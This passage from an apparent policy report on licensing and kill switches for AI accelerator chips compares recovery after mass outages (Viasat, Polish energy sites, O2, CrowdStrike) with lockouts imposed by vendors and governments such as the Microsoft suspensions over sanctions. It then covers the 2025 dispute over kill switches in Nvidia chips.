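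These measures would not stop an owner who wanted to use the thief's firmware. Under Petrie's 2024 design, that firmware could leave out the license check, so withholding licenses would have no effect, and the chipmaker could not force an update onto a chip that its owner kept offline. Only his 2025 design, which checks licenses in the silicon, would still require that owner's chips to have a license.

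## Mass disabling by attack and by accident

None of the stolen or leaked keys described so far stopped a large number of machines at once. Attackers and software suppliers have done so in other ways, and four events since 2018 give some idea of how long recovery takes. Two were attacks, on Viasat's satellite modems in February 2022 and on Polish energy sites in December 2025. The other two were accidents. An expired certificate took down the O2 mobile network in December 2018, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

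### Modems, wind farms and heating plants

On February 24, 2022, at about the time Russian troops invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection to KA-SAT, a satellite that the American company Viasat used to sell broadband. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder got into the system that managed the network and sent commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and most of these modems went offline within about 45 minutes.

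The intruder sent ordinary commands, and the modems carried them out because they came from the modems' usual management system. This did not require a signing key, and Viasat found no evidence that anyone had altered the modems' firmware or misused its update process.

Licensed chips could have the same weakness. An intruder in a cloud company's management network might delete the reserve licenses stored on thousands of chips, which would then stop when their current allowances ran out. In Petrie's 2024 design, an unused license stays valid, so an owner with copies stored elsewhere could reload them.

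The lockout was reversible because the modems were physically intact and a factory reset would have restored them. Some recovered after an over-the-air update. Viasat sold through distributors and rarely dealt with users directly, and it judged that replacing the other modems was the most efficient remedy. By March 30 it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems, the same remedy that permanently disabled modems would have required.

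The attack also cut the satellite link to 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). Enercon could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Grid operators could still limit their output, according to an Enercon statement reprinted in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. The turbines were still generating power in automatic mode, according to an earlier statement in Evwind.

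Reconnecting the turbines took much longer than disconnecting them. Enercon's teams had to replace the damaged hardware in the turbines or give a wind farm a mobile connection. After 26 days they had reconnected 677 wind farms and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. More than 95% of the turbines were back online by April 19, 54 days after the attack. Many farms had no backup link, and Enercon began preparing one to sell to them.

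The Polish attacks came on December 29, 2025, during a period of cold and snowstorms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attackers damaged controllers at no fewer than 30 wind and solar farms. The local grid company uses these controllers to monitor and operate each site. The farms kept generating, but the grid company could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska concluded that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped.

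At most of these sites the attackers installed corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. Newer versions of the firmware could check a digital signature before accepting an update, but operators had to turn the check on, and none had. Phil Tonkin of Dragos, an industrial security company, told SecurityWeek that some of the devices could not be restored in the field, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted Dragos as saying that the attackers had disabled key equipment "beyond repair at the site".

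AI accelerators such as the H100 check their firmware by default, so the same attack would fail unless the attacker had the chipmaker's firmware-signing key or found a flaw in the check. The Polish controllers had such a flaw, and an attacker could have bypassed the check even with it turned on until the manufacturer fixed the flaw in a later version.

The attackers also broke into two plants that supply heat and power. At the larger one, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data. At the smaller one, which supplies about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped several industrial controllers and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

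Staff returned the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, staff had assumed a contractor had made a mistake, and they began repairs while the attackers were still in the network. The resets also erased the controllers' logs. One device that the attackers had damaged to hide evidence of their activity would not start even after a reset.

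A licensed chip could not offer its owner a reset as a remedy, because the reset would presumably also clear the chip's record of used licenses. The designer could require the chipmaker's signature for each reset, but recovery would then depend on a key that the attack might have compromised.

### An expired certificate and a bad update

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson, a Swedish equipment maker, had supplied to O2. The software, which kept track of phones' connections as they moved around Britain, stopped working. All 25 million of O2's direct customers lost mobile data, and at times some could not make calls, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the regulator Ofcom.

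Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported that the fault also hit the Japanese network SoftBank, Transport for London's timetable service and some National Health Service trusts. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reported that it affected more than 11 countries. Networks in Britain and Japan failed on the same day because they ran the same software with the same expiry date in it.

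Ericsson had built the certificate into the code and had never told O2 that it could be a risk. Ofcom cleared O2 because O2's tests of supplied software, though rigorous, were not designed to find this kind of fault. O2 and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix. They then spent most of the next 11 hours restoring service in stages, since letting every phone reconnect at once could have overloaded the network.

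When Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026, PCs kept working because their firmware ignored the expiry date. An expired certificate in Ericsson's software, however, did stop a system. Aarne and Petrie's security processors would deliberately lock down when their firmware expired, and a forgotten expiry date elsewhere in a licensing system could have the same effect by accident. An auditor could look for such dates by setting a test chip's clock several years ahead.

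CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, as the software that protected the larger Polish plant did. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file that supplied 21 input values where Falcon expected 20, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then the file had reached an estimated 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of the affected computers ran critical services.

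Withdrawing the file did not help computers that had already crashed. At first, technicians had to repair each machine by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods only on July 22. It reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, and that the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

Those percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they count all Windows installations, including those that never crashed. If half had crashed, the 3% still missing on July 24 would have been 6% of the crashed machines.

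CrowdStrike already let customers run its main software one or two versions behind the latest, so that others would run into any problems first. That choice did not cover configuration files, which CrowdStrike classed as data and sent to everyone. It has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers some control over when they arrive.

Licenses are small data files that arrive often, so a licensing authority might test them less thoroughly than a chipmaker tests firmware. A license in a slightly different format could expose a bug in the code that reads it and crash every chip that loaded it. The authority could reduce this risk by sending any new format to a few chips first, and owners could keep some licenses in the old format.

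### Recovery times

| Event | What stopped | How quickly | Recovery | Hands-on repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2 and Ericsson, 2018 (accident) | Central software serving 25 million direct customers | At once | Almost 23 hours | Not on customers' phones |
| Viasat, 2022 (attack) | Tens of thousands of modems, including links to 5,800 turbines | Mostly within 45 minutes | Over 95% of the turbines reconnected after 54 days | At most sites |
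| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | 8.5 million Windows computers | Within 78 minutes | About 99% of installations online after ten days | On each machine at first |
| Poland, 2025 (attack) | Controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms and one heating plant | Within a day | Short outage at the heating plant; some farm controllers beyond repair on site | Yes |

The number of disabled devices was a poor predictor of recovery time. Enercon took far longer to reconnect 5,800 turbines than CrowdStrike's customers took to restore millions of computers. Most of those customers presumably had technical staff near the machines and needed no new parts, whereas Enercon had to send people with new hardware to more than a thousand wind farms.

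Finding the fix also took much less time than applying it, except at O2, where the two took about the same time. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in just over an hour, then spent the next ten days helping customers repair their machines. Viasat's engineers established that a factory reset would work, but somebody had to reset each modem.

The three largest failures spread too fast to contain by hand, so only precautions taken in advance could limit the damage. The KA-SAT attack reached only one part of the network. Viasat managed its government and mobile customers separately, and they kept their service. Petrie's batch keys would divide a licensing system in a similar way.

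If a licensing authority stopped issuing licenses, each chip would keep working until it used up its allowance, so the chips would fail more slowly than the modems did. Malicious firmware would disable them without this delay.

An attacker can also choose when to strike. The attack on Viasat coincided with an invasion, and the attacks in Poland with freezing weather just before New Year's Eve. An attacker who could lock AI chips would probably wait for a similar moment, so the damage from accidental outages may be a poor guide to the damage from a deliberate one.

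### What would stop if AI accelerators did

Licensed accelerators are unlikely to be in wide use before the 2030s. Judging what a lockout would do in 2026 therefore requires imagining that all the accelerators now in data centers needed licenses and that no more licenses were coming.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the hospitals, banks, government departments or military units that would lose an essential service if AI chips were disabled en masse. The best measurements of a mass outage in hospitals are of ordinary computers. Tully, Rao and colleagues (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025) scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 American hospitals that used the same brand of electronic health record. On the day of the CrowdStrike update, services at 759 of them (34%) stopped responding.

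Of the 1,098 services that had failed, the researchers judged that 239, or about 22%, bore directly on patient care, including access to medical records, scans and fetal monitors. They classed more than half as irrelevant to care or could not identify them. Most hospitals recovered the same day, but about 8% of those whose outages the researchers found by scanning network addresses needed more than 48 hours. The network scans showed only whether a system answered over the internet, so the researchers could not use them to establish what happened to patients.

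The American Hospital Association reported in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) that some hospitals delayed or canceled procedures or diverted patients, while others noticed little or nothing. Some were affected because local emergency call centers were down. Tully and colleagues add that the update affected large American banks and federal government systems, and that airlines canceled thousands of flights.

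An AI lockout in 2026 would probably do less harm to hospitals than CrowdStrike's update did. The update disabled the computers staff used to look up records. A hospital that used a language model to draft clinical notes would still have the records, and its doctors could type the notes themselves. If the lockout stopped data center software that sorted scans by urgency, radiologists could read them in order of arrival, although a stroke patient might wait longer.

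The damage would be greater where people need the chip's output immediately and can't do the work themselves. A bank that screened card payments with a model on a locked chip would have to choose between approving payments unchecked and holding them. A government office could process benefit claims by hand, but only if it still employed enough people who knew how. As organizations give more of their work to AI and let the staff who used to do it leave, the same lockout would do more harm.

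Defense is the hardest case to assess because armed forces rarely disclose which systems are essential to them. A government could protect its military by exempting it from licensing. Separate management happened to protect Viasat's government customers in a similar way. Countries would find it harder to agree on an exemption in a treaty limiting AI training, because a military data center would be an obvious place to hide forbidden work.

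Nvidia has argued against kill switches in its chips by pointing out that CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems contain its GPUs. Petrie's designs are for high-end accelerators such as the H100, and a rule that covered only those would not affect a scanner's GPU. The scanner would still produce images during a lockout, even if it normally sent them to a data center for analysis.

The distinction could fail if lawmakers define licensed chips too broadly, or if a chipmaker uses the same firmware-signing key for both kinds of product. A thief with that key could make malicious firmware for scanners as well as data center chips. Equipment in hospitals and control towers would also be harder to repair, because technicians would have to visit each site, as Enercon's did.

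### Cloud companies and spare capacity

A few cloud companies own many of the accelerators that other organizations use, so those organizations may depend on the same company without knowing it. When O2's network failed in 2018, customers of Tesco Mobile, Sky Mobile and Giffgaff also lost service because all three companies used that network. Similarly, AI tools that a hospital buys from three different suppliers may all run in the same data centers.

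Organizations can protect themselves against the failure of one cloud company by signing up with a second. This would not be enough under a licensing scheme, since both companies' chips might need licenses from the same authority.

Concentration would make recovery easier in other respects. A cloud company has technicians in its data centers, and thousands of broken accelerators might be in one building instead of spread across many sites. The company could also suspend the training of new models to free working chips for hospitals and banks. Viasat replaced many of its modems, but a cloud company could seldom replace every chip, because high-end accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each and nobody keeps a large stock of spares.

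Reserve licenses would be the main protection if the authority stopped issuing new ones. One reserve license per chip, lasting 7.7 days as in Petrie's 2024 example, would easily have outlasted the O2 outage and covered most of the ten days that followed the CrowdStrike update, but only a seventh of the 54 days Enercon needed.

An owner could keep operating much longer by rationing computing. Licenses in the 2024 design count clock cycles, so they do not run down while a chip is switched off. If a cloud company had one unused license for each chip and shut down nine-tenths of its chips as soon as the outage began, it could run each tenth in turn until that tenth's licenses ran out, and keep a tenth of its capacity working for 77 days. This would be enough only if essential work needed no more than a tenth of the capacity and the company knew which customers' work was essential.

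Rationing would be riskier under the 2025 design because restarting a chip wipes its allowance. A chip left on but idle should keep most of its allowance, but every chip would have to stay on throughout.

Customers with essential work might also move to chips that need no license, such as older accelerators, consumer GPUs or ordinary processors, which can run smaller models. These would be scarce during a lockout, and without government intervention they would go to whoever paid most. An authority would have good reason to phase out unlicensed accelerators, since anyone could use them for work it had forbidden, but doing so would reduce the spare capacity available in a lockout.

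Restarting would also take time, as O2 found. Under the 2025 design, a data center restarting 1,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each would have to collect ten million signatures while others made similar requests. The authority would need either many times the signing capacity it used in a normal week or a published order in which it would serve owners. Tully and colleagues observed that no American organization they knew of could monitor the availability of hospitals' critical technology in near-real time, so an authority that wanted to restore hospitals first might not know which ones were in trouble.

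Malicious or faulty firmware can stop a chip that has plenty of licenses, so neither rationing nor faster signing would help against it. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its faulty file escaped it. A cloud company could protect some of its chips in the same way by installing each firmware release on most of them and waiting a week or two to update the rest. The chips still waiting would lack the latest security fixes, and an authority trying to retire a stolen firmware key would want them updated first.

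## Lockouts by vendors and governments

Every lockout described so far began with an intruder or a mistake. A vendor or a government can also lock out a user with powers it already holds. The victim then has no theft to discover or fault to repair, and must either persuade the vendor or government to reverse its decision or find a way to manage without its cooperation.

### Stolen farm machines

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied Agrotek's John Deere dealership and shipped some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. CNN, citing an unnamed Ukrainian businessman, reported on May 1 that the thieves could not use the equipment because it had been locked remotely. According to Farm Equipment (2022), the thieves took 27 machines worth almost $5 million, and GPS signals last placed the equipment in the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt.

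It is unclear who sent the command. Farm Equipment credits the dealer, but The Drive (2022) notes that the reports did not name anyone and that John Deere can control various functions of its machines wirelessly. None of the accounts mentions a law or a court order, and a dealer disabling its own stolen goods would seldom need one. The thieves got no notice and had nobody to appeal to. It is unknown whether they later got around the lock.

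Supporters of chip licensing want to use lockouts against smugglers in a similar way. The Melitopol case was easy because it was clear who had stolen what. A licensing authority would often know less. For example, a data center might have bought smuggled chips in good faith from a reseller, or a seller might report chips as stolen during a payment dispute.

### Trains that stopped in a rival's workshop

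The Polish manufacturer Newag built the Impuls passenger trains that Lower Silesian Railway runs in southwest Poland. An independent workshop, SPS, won the job of maintaining some of them but could not get them to start. RAILTARGET reports that when SPS coupled a working train to a disabled one to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements, and SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty a day.

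Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RAILTARGET reports that 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who copied and analyzed the control software. They concluded that Newag had programmed trains to lock themselves in certain circumstances, such as a stay at a rival's workshop. They got the trains running again, and Polish media published the story in late 2023.

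Newag disputes these findings. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reports that Newag demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service. In a statement quoted by Railway Technology, Dragon Sector said that it had not changed the code and that all the trains still ran on Newag's original software. It also said that nobody can update that software over the phone network or the internet. If so, someone must have installed any lock on the trains in person before they reached SPS.

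In July 2024 Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). Newag estimated the harm to its reputation at €1.37 million (Railway Supply, *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains*, 2024).

If the researchers are right, someone at Newag decided to lock the trains when the code was written, and each train then stopped without anyone deciding again. Newag denies installing a lock, so it has offered no legal basis for one. The railway and SPS got no notice, and the only company they could complain to was Newag, which they came to suspect. They got the trains running again by paying outsiders to read the software.

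Newag's copyright claim could matter to chip owners. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Top System that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, even if the correction means disabling a function. According to an article reposted by mjd.id.au (2024), Newag accepted when its case opened in August 2024 that the researchers had not modified its software. This may help Newag, because it is harder to argue that the researchers were correcting an error if they changed nothing.

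An owner who suspected a hidden lock in an AI chip would be in a weaker position than SPS. The chipmaker might encrypt the firmware, and an authority could easily mistake an attempt to read it for an attempt to evade licensing. Independent auditors would have to look for such a lock in the source code before the chipmaker signed the release.

### Nayara Energy's twelve days

Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day. On July 18, 2025, the European Union included it in a new round of sanctions against Russia. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara because of the European sanctions.

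Nayara said it had received no warning. Its employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company could not reach its own data although it had paid for the software, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025). It temporarily turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

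That complaint had some merit. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there. They would cover Microsoft's European subsidiaries, but it is not clear that they cover a service delivered in India. Microsoft declined to comment at first, so its legal reasoning is not public.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, and on July 28 Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice to Microsoft, formally requiring it to respond. Microsoft restored the services before he ruled, and Nayara withdrew its case on July 30. The outage therefore lasted twelve days at most. *Microsoft restores services to sanctioned Indian refiner* quotes a company statement that Microsoft was in talks with the European Union "towards service continuity".

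*Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that Kaurav saw no reason to keep the matter pending, allowed Nayara to withdraw its petition, and gave it leave to return if the same thing happened again. Whether Microsoft may suspend an Indian customer because of European sanctions remains undecided. The headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) overstates the outcome because it relies on Nayara's own account, in which the court disposed of the petition in Nayara's favor.

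Losing email did not stop the refinery. Nayara did cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. If Nayara had relied on licensed chips, a chip that received its last license on the day of the sanctions, with the allowance in Petrie's 2024 example, would have stopped on July 25 or 26, before the court took its first step.

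Microsoft moved more slowly two months later, when no sanctions were involved. On August 6 *The Guardian* had published allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on August 15, and 41 days later its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what it offers to customers. A company that could face penalties for serving a sanctioned customer has a strong reason to suspend service before investigating, but Microsoft did not face that threat here and investigated first.

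### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and similar offenses. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions over the court's attempts to investigate or prosecute Americans and citizens of allies such as Israel. The order uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. American companies may not provide services to anyone sanctioned under the order, and violators risk a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026).

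Members of the court's staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Molly Quell, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, May 15, 2025). British banks had also blocked his accounts.

Microsoft has given more than one version of what happened. On May 28, Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped serving the court. The quoted wording leaves unclear who disconnected Khan. The claim of uninterrupted service is compatible with the AP's report, since one person can lose an account while the organization keeps its contract.

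In February 2026, Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice president, told British members of parliament that the court had decided to end the service, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Martin Wrigley, one of the MPs, replied that Khan would have had no reason to stop using his own account. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the evidence and apologized for an "inaccuracy", according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarizes a story in The Register. The correction makes it hard to argue that the court alone made the decision.

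The lockout did not surprise Khan, because the sanctions were public and Microsoft was already talking to the court. He could ask the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, to take him off the list, or he could sue in an American court, but the ban would normally have stayed in force while he waited. He does not appear to have regained the account.

The court began to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. Staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw, and the court paid salaries several months in advance. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package developed by a German state-owned company. Other services will take longer to replace. In 2022, for example, the prosecutor's office signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud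 software stores and analyzes its evidence.

### Sanctions on the whole court

On August 18, 2026, the United States listed more people, and OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave anyone doing business with them until September 17 to wind up their dealings. A general license is a published exemption from sanctions, unrelated to a chip license. OFAC had allowed the same 30 days in 2025 after it listed Francesca Albanese, a United Nations human rights expert. Both periods began with the listing, so people had time to adjust but no chance to object beforehand.

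On October 9 the State Department listed the court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) describes four exemptions that OFAC issued the same day. The broadest allows routine dealings, such as paying rent and salaries, until April 7, 2027. The State Department may adjust that period depending on whether the court's member countries make "meaningful progress" on American complaints. Another exemption allows email, cloud storage, cybersecurity and business software to continue with no end date. None of the four permits dealings with people the United States has listed individually.

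Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) quotes Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar at Georgetown University, who read the software exemption as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for independence from American technology. If so, it had limited success. The Week's *America's war on the ICC* reports that the court has had to find European alternatives to American software. It has also had to end its relationship with the French insurer Axa, which does business in the United States, although the exemption that runs until April covers insurance.

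Companies outside the United States often obey US sanctions because they could otherwise lose access to American banks, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, said her credit cards were canceled after the United States sanctioned her, although they had been issued in Canada and the Netherlands.

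Legal challenges have been slow. Human Rights Watch and three other organizations sued on August 11 to strike down the sanctions regime. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are also suing to overturn their listings and the order behind them. Neither lawsuit prevented the October listing.

The October action needed only an existing emergency order and a new name on a list. OFAC had to exempt the court's American email and cloud services, which the listing would otherwise have made unlawful. Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk* reported that David Newman, an American lawyer who appeared alongside Microsoft at a press event in Dublin, said there was "no standing kill switch" in American law. He is right in the narrow sense that no statute exists specifically to turn off another country's technology.

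### A licensing authority under one country's sanctions law

If an American company held the license-signing key, signing a license for an owner on a sanctions list would probably count as providing a forbidden service, so the company would refuse without being threatened. If a government agency held the key, it would be very unlikely to keep licensing the chips of an owner its own government was trying to isolate. Either way, chips would stop if their owner was on a sanctions list. Neither Khan nor the court was listed for anything to do with AI. Ansari warned about this leverage, and China's complaint about Nvidia chips reflects a similar worry.

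Under American law, a company also counts as listed if listed persons own half or more of it. An authority would therefore have to trace the ownership of every chip operator and keep that information current, since each chip running continuously would need about 47 licenses a year.

Uncertainty about sanctions would do more damage with remotely licensed chips than with ordinary software. A software customer keeps its service while the vendor is unsure whether sanctions apply, but a chip stops within days if an unsure licensing authority sets a request aside for legal review. Groups that support the ICC already complain that terms such as "material support" are too vague to apply with confidence, and the Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to discourage them from doing more than the sanctions require. A chip authority could cause a lockout without being overcautious,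 just by delaying its decision.

A license in Petrie's 2024 design names a chip, not the customer using it, so the authority could not cut off one customer of a cloud company. The company would have to do that through its own accounts, as happened to Khan. Sanctions on the company would stop the chips that all its customers use.

OFAC could exempt chip licenses, as it exempted the court's email, but it could also withdraw the exemption. The authority could protect owners more firmly by issuing enough reserve licenses to cover a fixed grace period on the day it decided to refuse an owner. Four licenses in Petrie's example would keep a chip running for 30 days, and 24 would cover the 180 days that the ICC got. No later order could revoke them without new firmware, which the owner need not install. Microsoft offers something similar for software. Milward told the MPs about Azure Local, a version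 of its cloud that customers can run disconnected for a time.

The grace period would also apply to dangerous projects, so an authority would want an exception that let it stop some chips immediately. Someone would have to decide which cases qualified, and a government might interpret the exception broadly. The ICC sanctions, for example, rest legally on a declared national emergency.

### Safeguards in each case

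The table considers how four safeguards might have changed each outcome. The Newag row assumes that the researchers are right.

| Case | Advance notice with reasons | Independent appeal | Automatic end to the lockout | Approval from an outside signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere | Would have warned the thieves | No rightful user to protect | Would have freed the machines for the thieves | Little change, since the theft was plain |
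| Newag | Would have exposed the lock before SPS took the work | Could have ordered Newag to release the trains | Would have restarted the trains | Could have rejected software that contained the lock |
| Nayara | Time to copy its data and go to court first | Existed, and services returned within two days of the court's first step | Little change, since the outage was already short | An Indian signer could have kept services running |
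| Khan's email | Little change, since he and the court knew of the sanctions | Would have helped only if he kept the account while waiting | Would have restored the account unless Washington renewed the ban | A signer outside American law could have kept it open |
| The whole court, 2026 | Time to find other suppliers | The same as for Khan | The same as for Khan | The same, if the signer accepted the risk of sanctions |

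Requiring notice, reasons and a chance to appeal helped, or would have helped, where a company had acted on a doubtful reading of the law and a court could hold it accountable. Nayara could go to an Indian court because Microsoft does business in India. The judge did not have to rule, which suggests that Microsoft had not been sure it was obliged to suspend the service. Khan's case was harder because the ban came from a government. A Dutch court could perhaps have ordered Microsoft's local subsidiary to reconnect him, but employees in the United States might then have faced prosecution.

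To help, an appeal also has to finish before the chips stop, or keep them running until it does. The Delhi court first acted ten days after the EU's sanctions, and the American lawsuit over the ICC was two months old when Washington listed the whole court. An authority could promise to keep issuing licenses during an appeal, but a government that ordered a refusal could also order the authority to break that promise. According to Milward, Microsoft has offered to defend its government customers in American courts, which gives them a well-funded ally but no guarantee of service if it loses.

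Making lockouts expire automatically would help somewhat even against a government. Sanctions stay in place indefinitely unless someone lifts them. If each refusal of a license lapsed after, say, 90 days, the authority would have to renew it openly and give its reasons again. This would not have protected Khan from an administration determined to isolate him, but it would help an owner whom officials had listed by mistake or forgotten. A lock on stolen chips should instead stay on until the rightful owner asks to lift it.

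For Newag, an outside signer's approval would have mattered earlier, before the firmware was released. Once software has stopped a train or chip, no one is making a decision that an appeal could quickly reverse. An outside signer would have to approve each firmware release, as in Aarne and Petrie's design, as well as the licenses.

The proposal to accept a signature from any one of several states would protect owners against one government's sanctions only if a signer in another state was willing to sign. The United States can punish foreigners who provide technological support to a listed person, or who cause an American bank to handle a forbidden payment. A European signer that kept a listed owner's chips running could therefore be listed itself. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, and Belgium has called for blocking measures to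 protect the ICC. If the EU extended the statute to the ICC sanctions, and applied the same approach to chip licenses, European law would require a European signer to sign despite the risk of American sanctions.

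## The dispute over kill switches in Nvidia chips, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft could cut off Nayara because Microsoft ran the email service. Nvidia sells its chips, and other companies run most of them, so it is less clear whether Nvidia could stop a customer's chips. In July 2025 the Chinese government demanded an answer from Nvidia, which replied that none of its chips has a kill switch. At the time, Congress was considering a bill that critics said could lead to one.

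Much of the dispute comes from confusing three capabilities. Location reporting reveals where a chip is, but the chip keeps working wherever it is. A license requirement, as in Petrie's designs, stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A disabling command stops a chip that would otherwise keep running, much as the remote lock stopped the stolen John Deere machines.

A license requirement and a disabling command are both kill switches because each lets someone other than the owner stop the chip. Location reporting is a kill switch only when combined with something that acts on the reported location, such as geofencing, which makes a device shut itself down outside a permitted area.

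### The bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025, in response to smuggling. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Companies with export licenses would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been the target of tampering.

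The bill defined a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which is broad enough to include a padlock or an off-switch. The text did not mention kill switches, but it could have led to a requirement for them. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would have had to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce judged any of them appropriate, it would have had to require them on exported chips within another two years.

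In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law interpreted the reference to modifying illegally acquired chips as a possible path to slowing chips down or fitting them with a kill switch. That was a fair reading, since it is hard to see what else modifying them would mean. The study also had to consider whether each method would add new vulnerabilities, so Commerce could have rejected them all.

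### China summons Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. The H20 is a weaker variant of the H100 that Nvidia made to fit US export limits for China. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales in April, then agreed about two weeks before the summons to let them resume.

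The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also cited claims by unnamed American AI experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents, but it does not appear to have published any technical evidence of a backdoor.

The lawmakers' calls for location checks were poor evidence that the H20 already had them. If Congress had to pass a law to get the checks into exported chips, the chips probably did not have them yet. Concern about the future was better founded, because the bill then before the Senate could have led to a kill switch within three years of becoming law. China would also have had to trust Nvidia's firmware updates in the meantime.

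### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

Nvidia published its reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August 2025. The reply is addressed to the "pundits and policymakers" who want built-in controls, and does not mention China. In it, Nvidia denies that its chips have any such controls. Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, so anyone who breaks into one place can stop everything that depends on it. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

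Nvidia accepts some remote features, such as software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. It objects to hardware controls that the owner cannot remove, and Petrie's 2025 design would be such a control.

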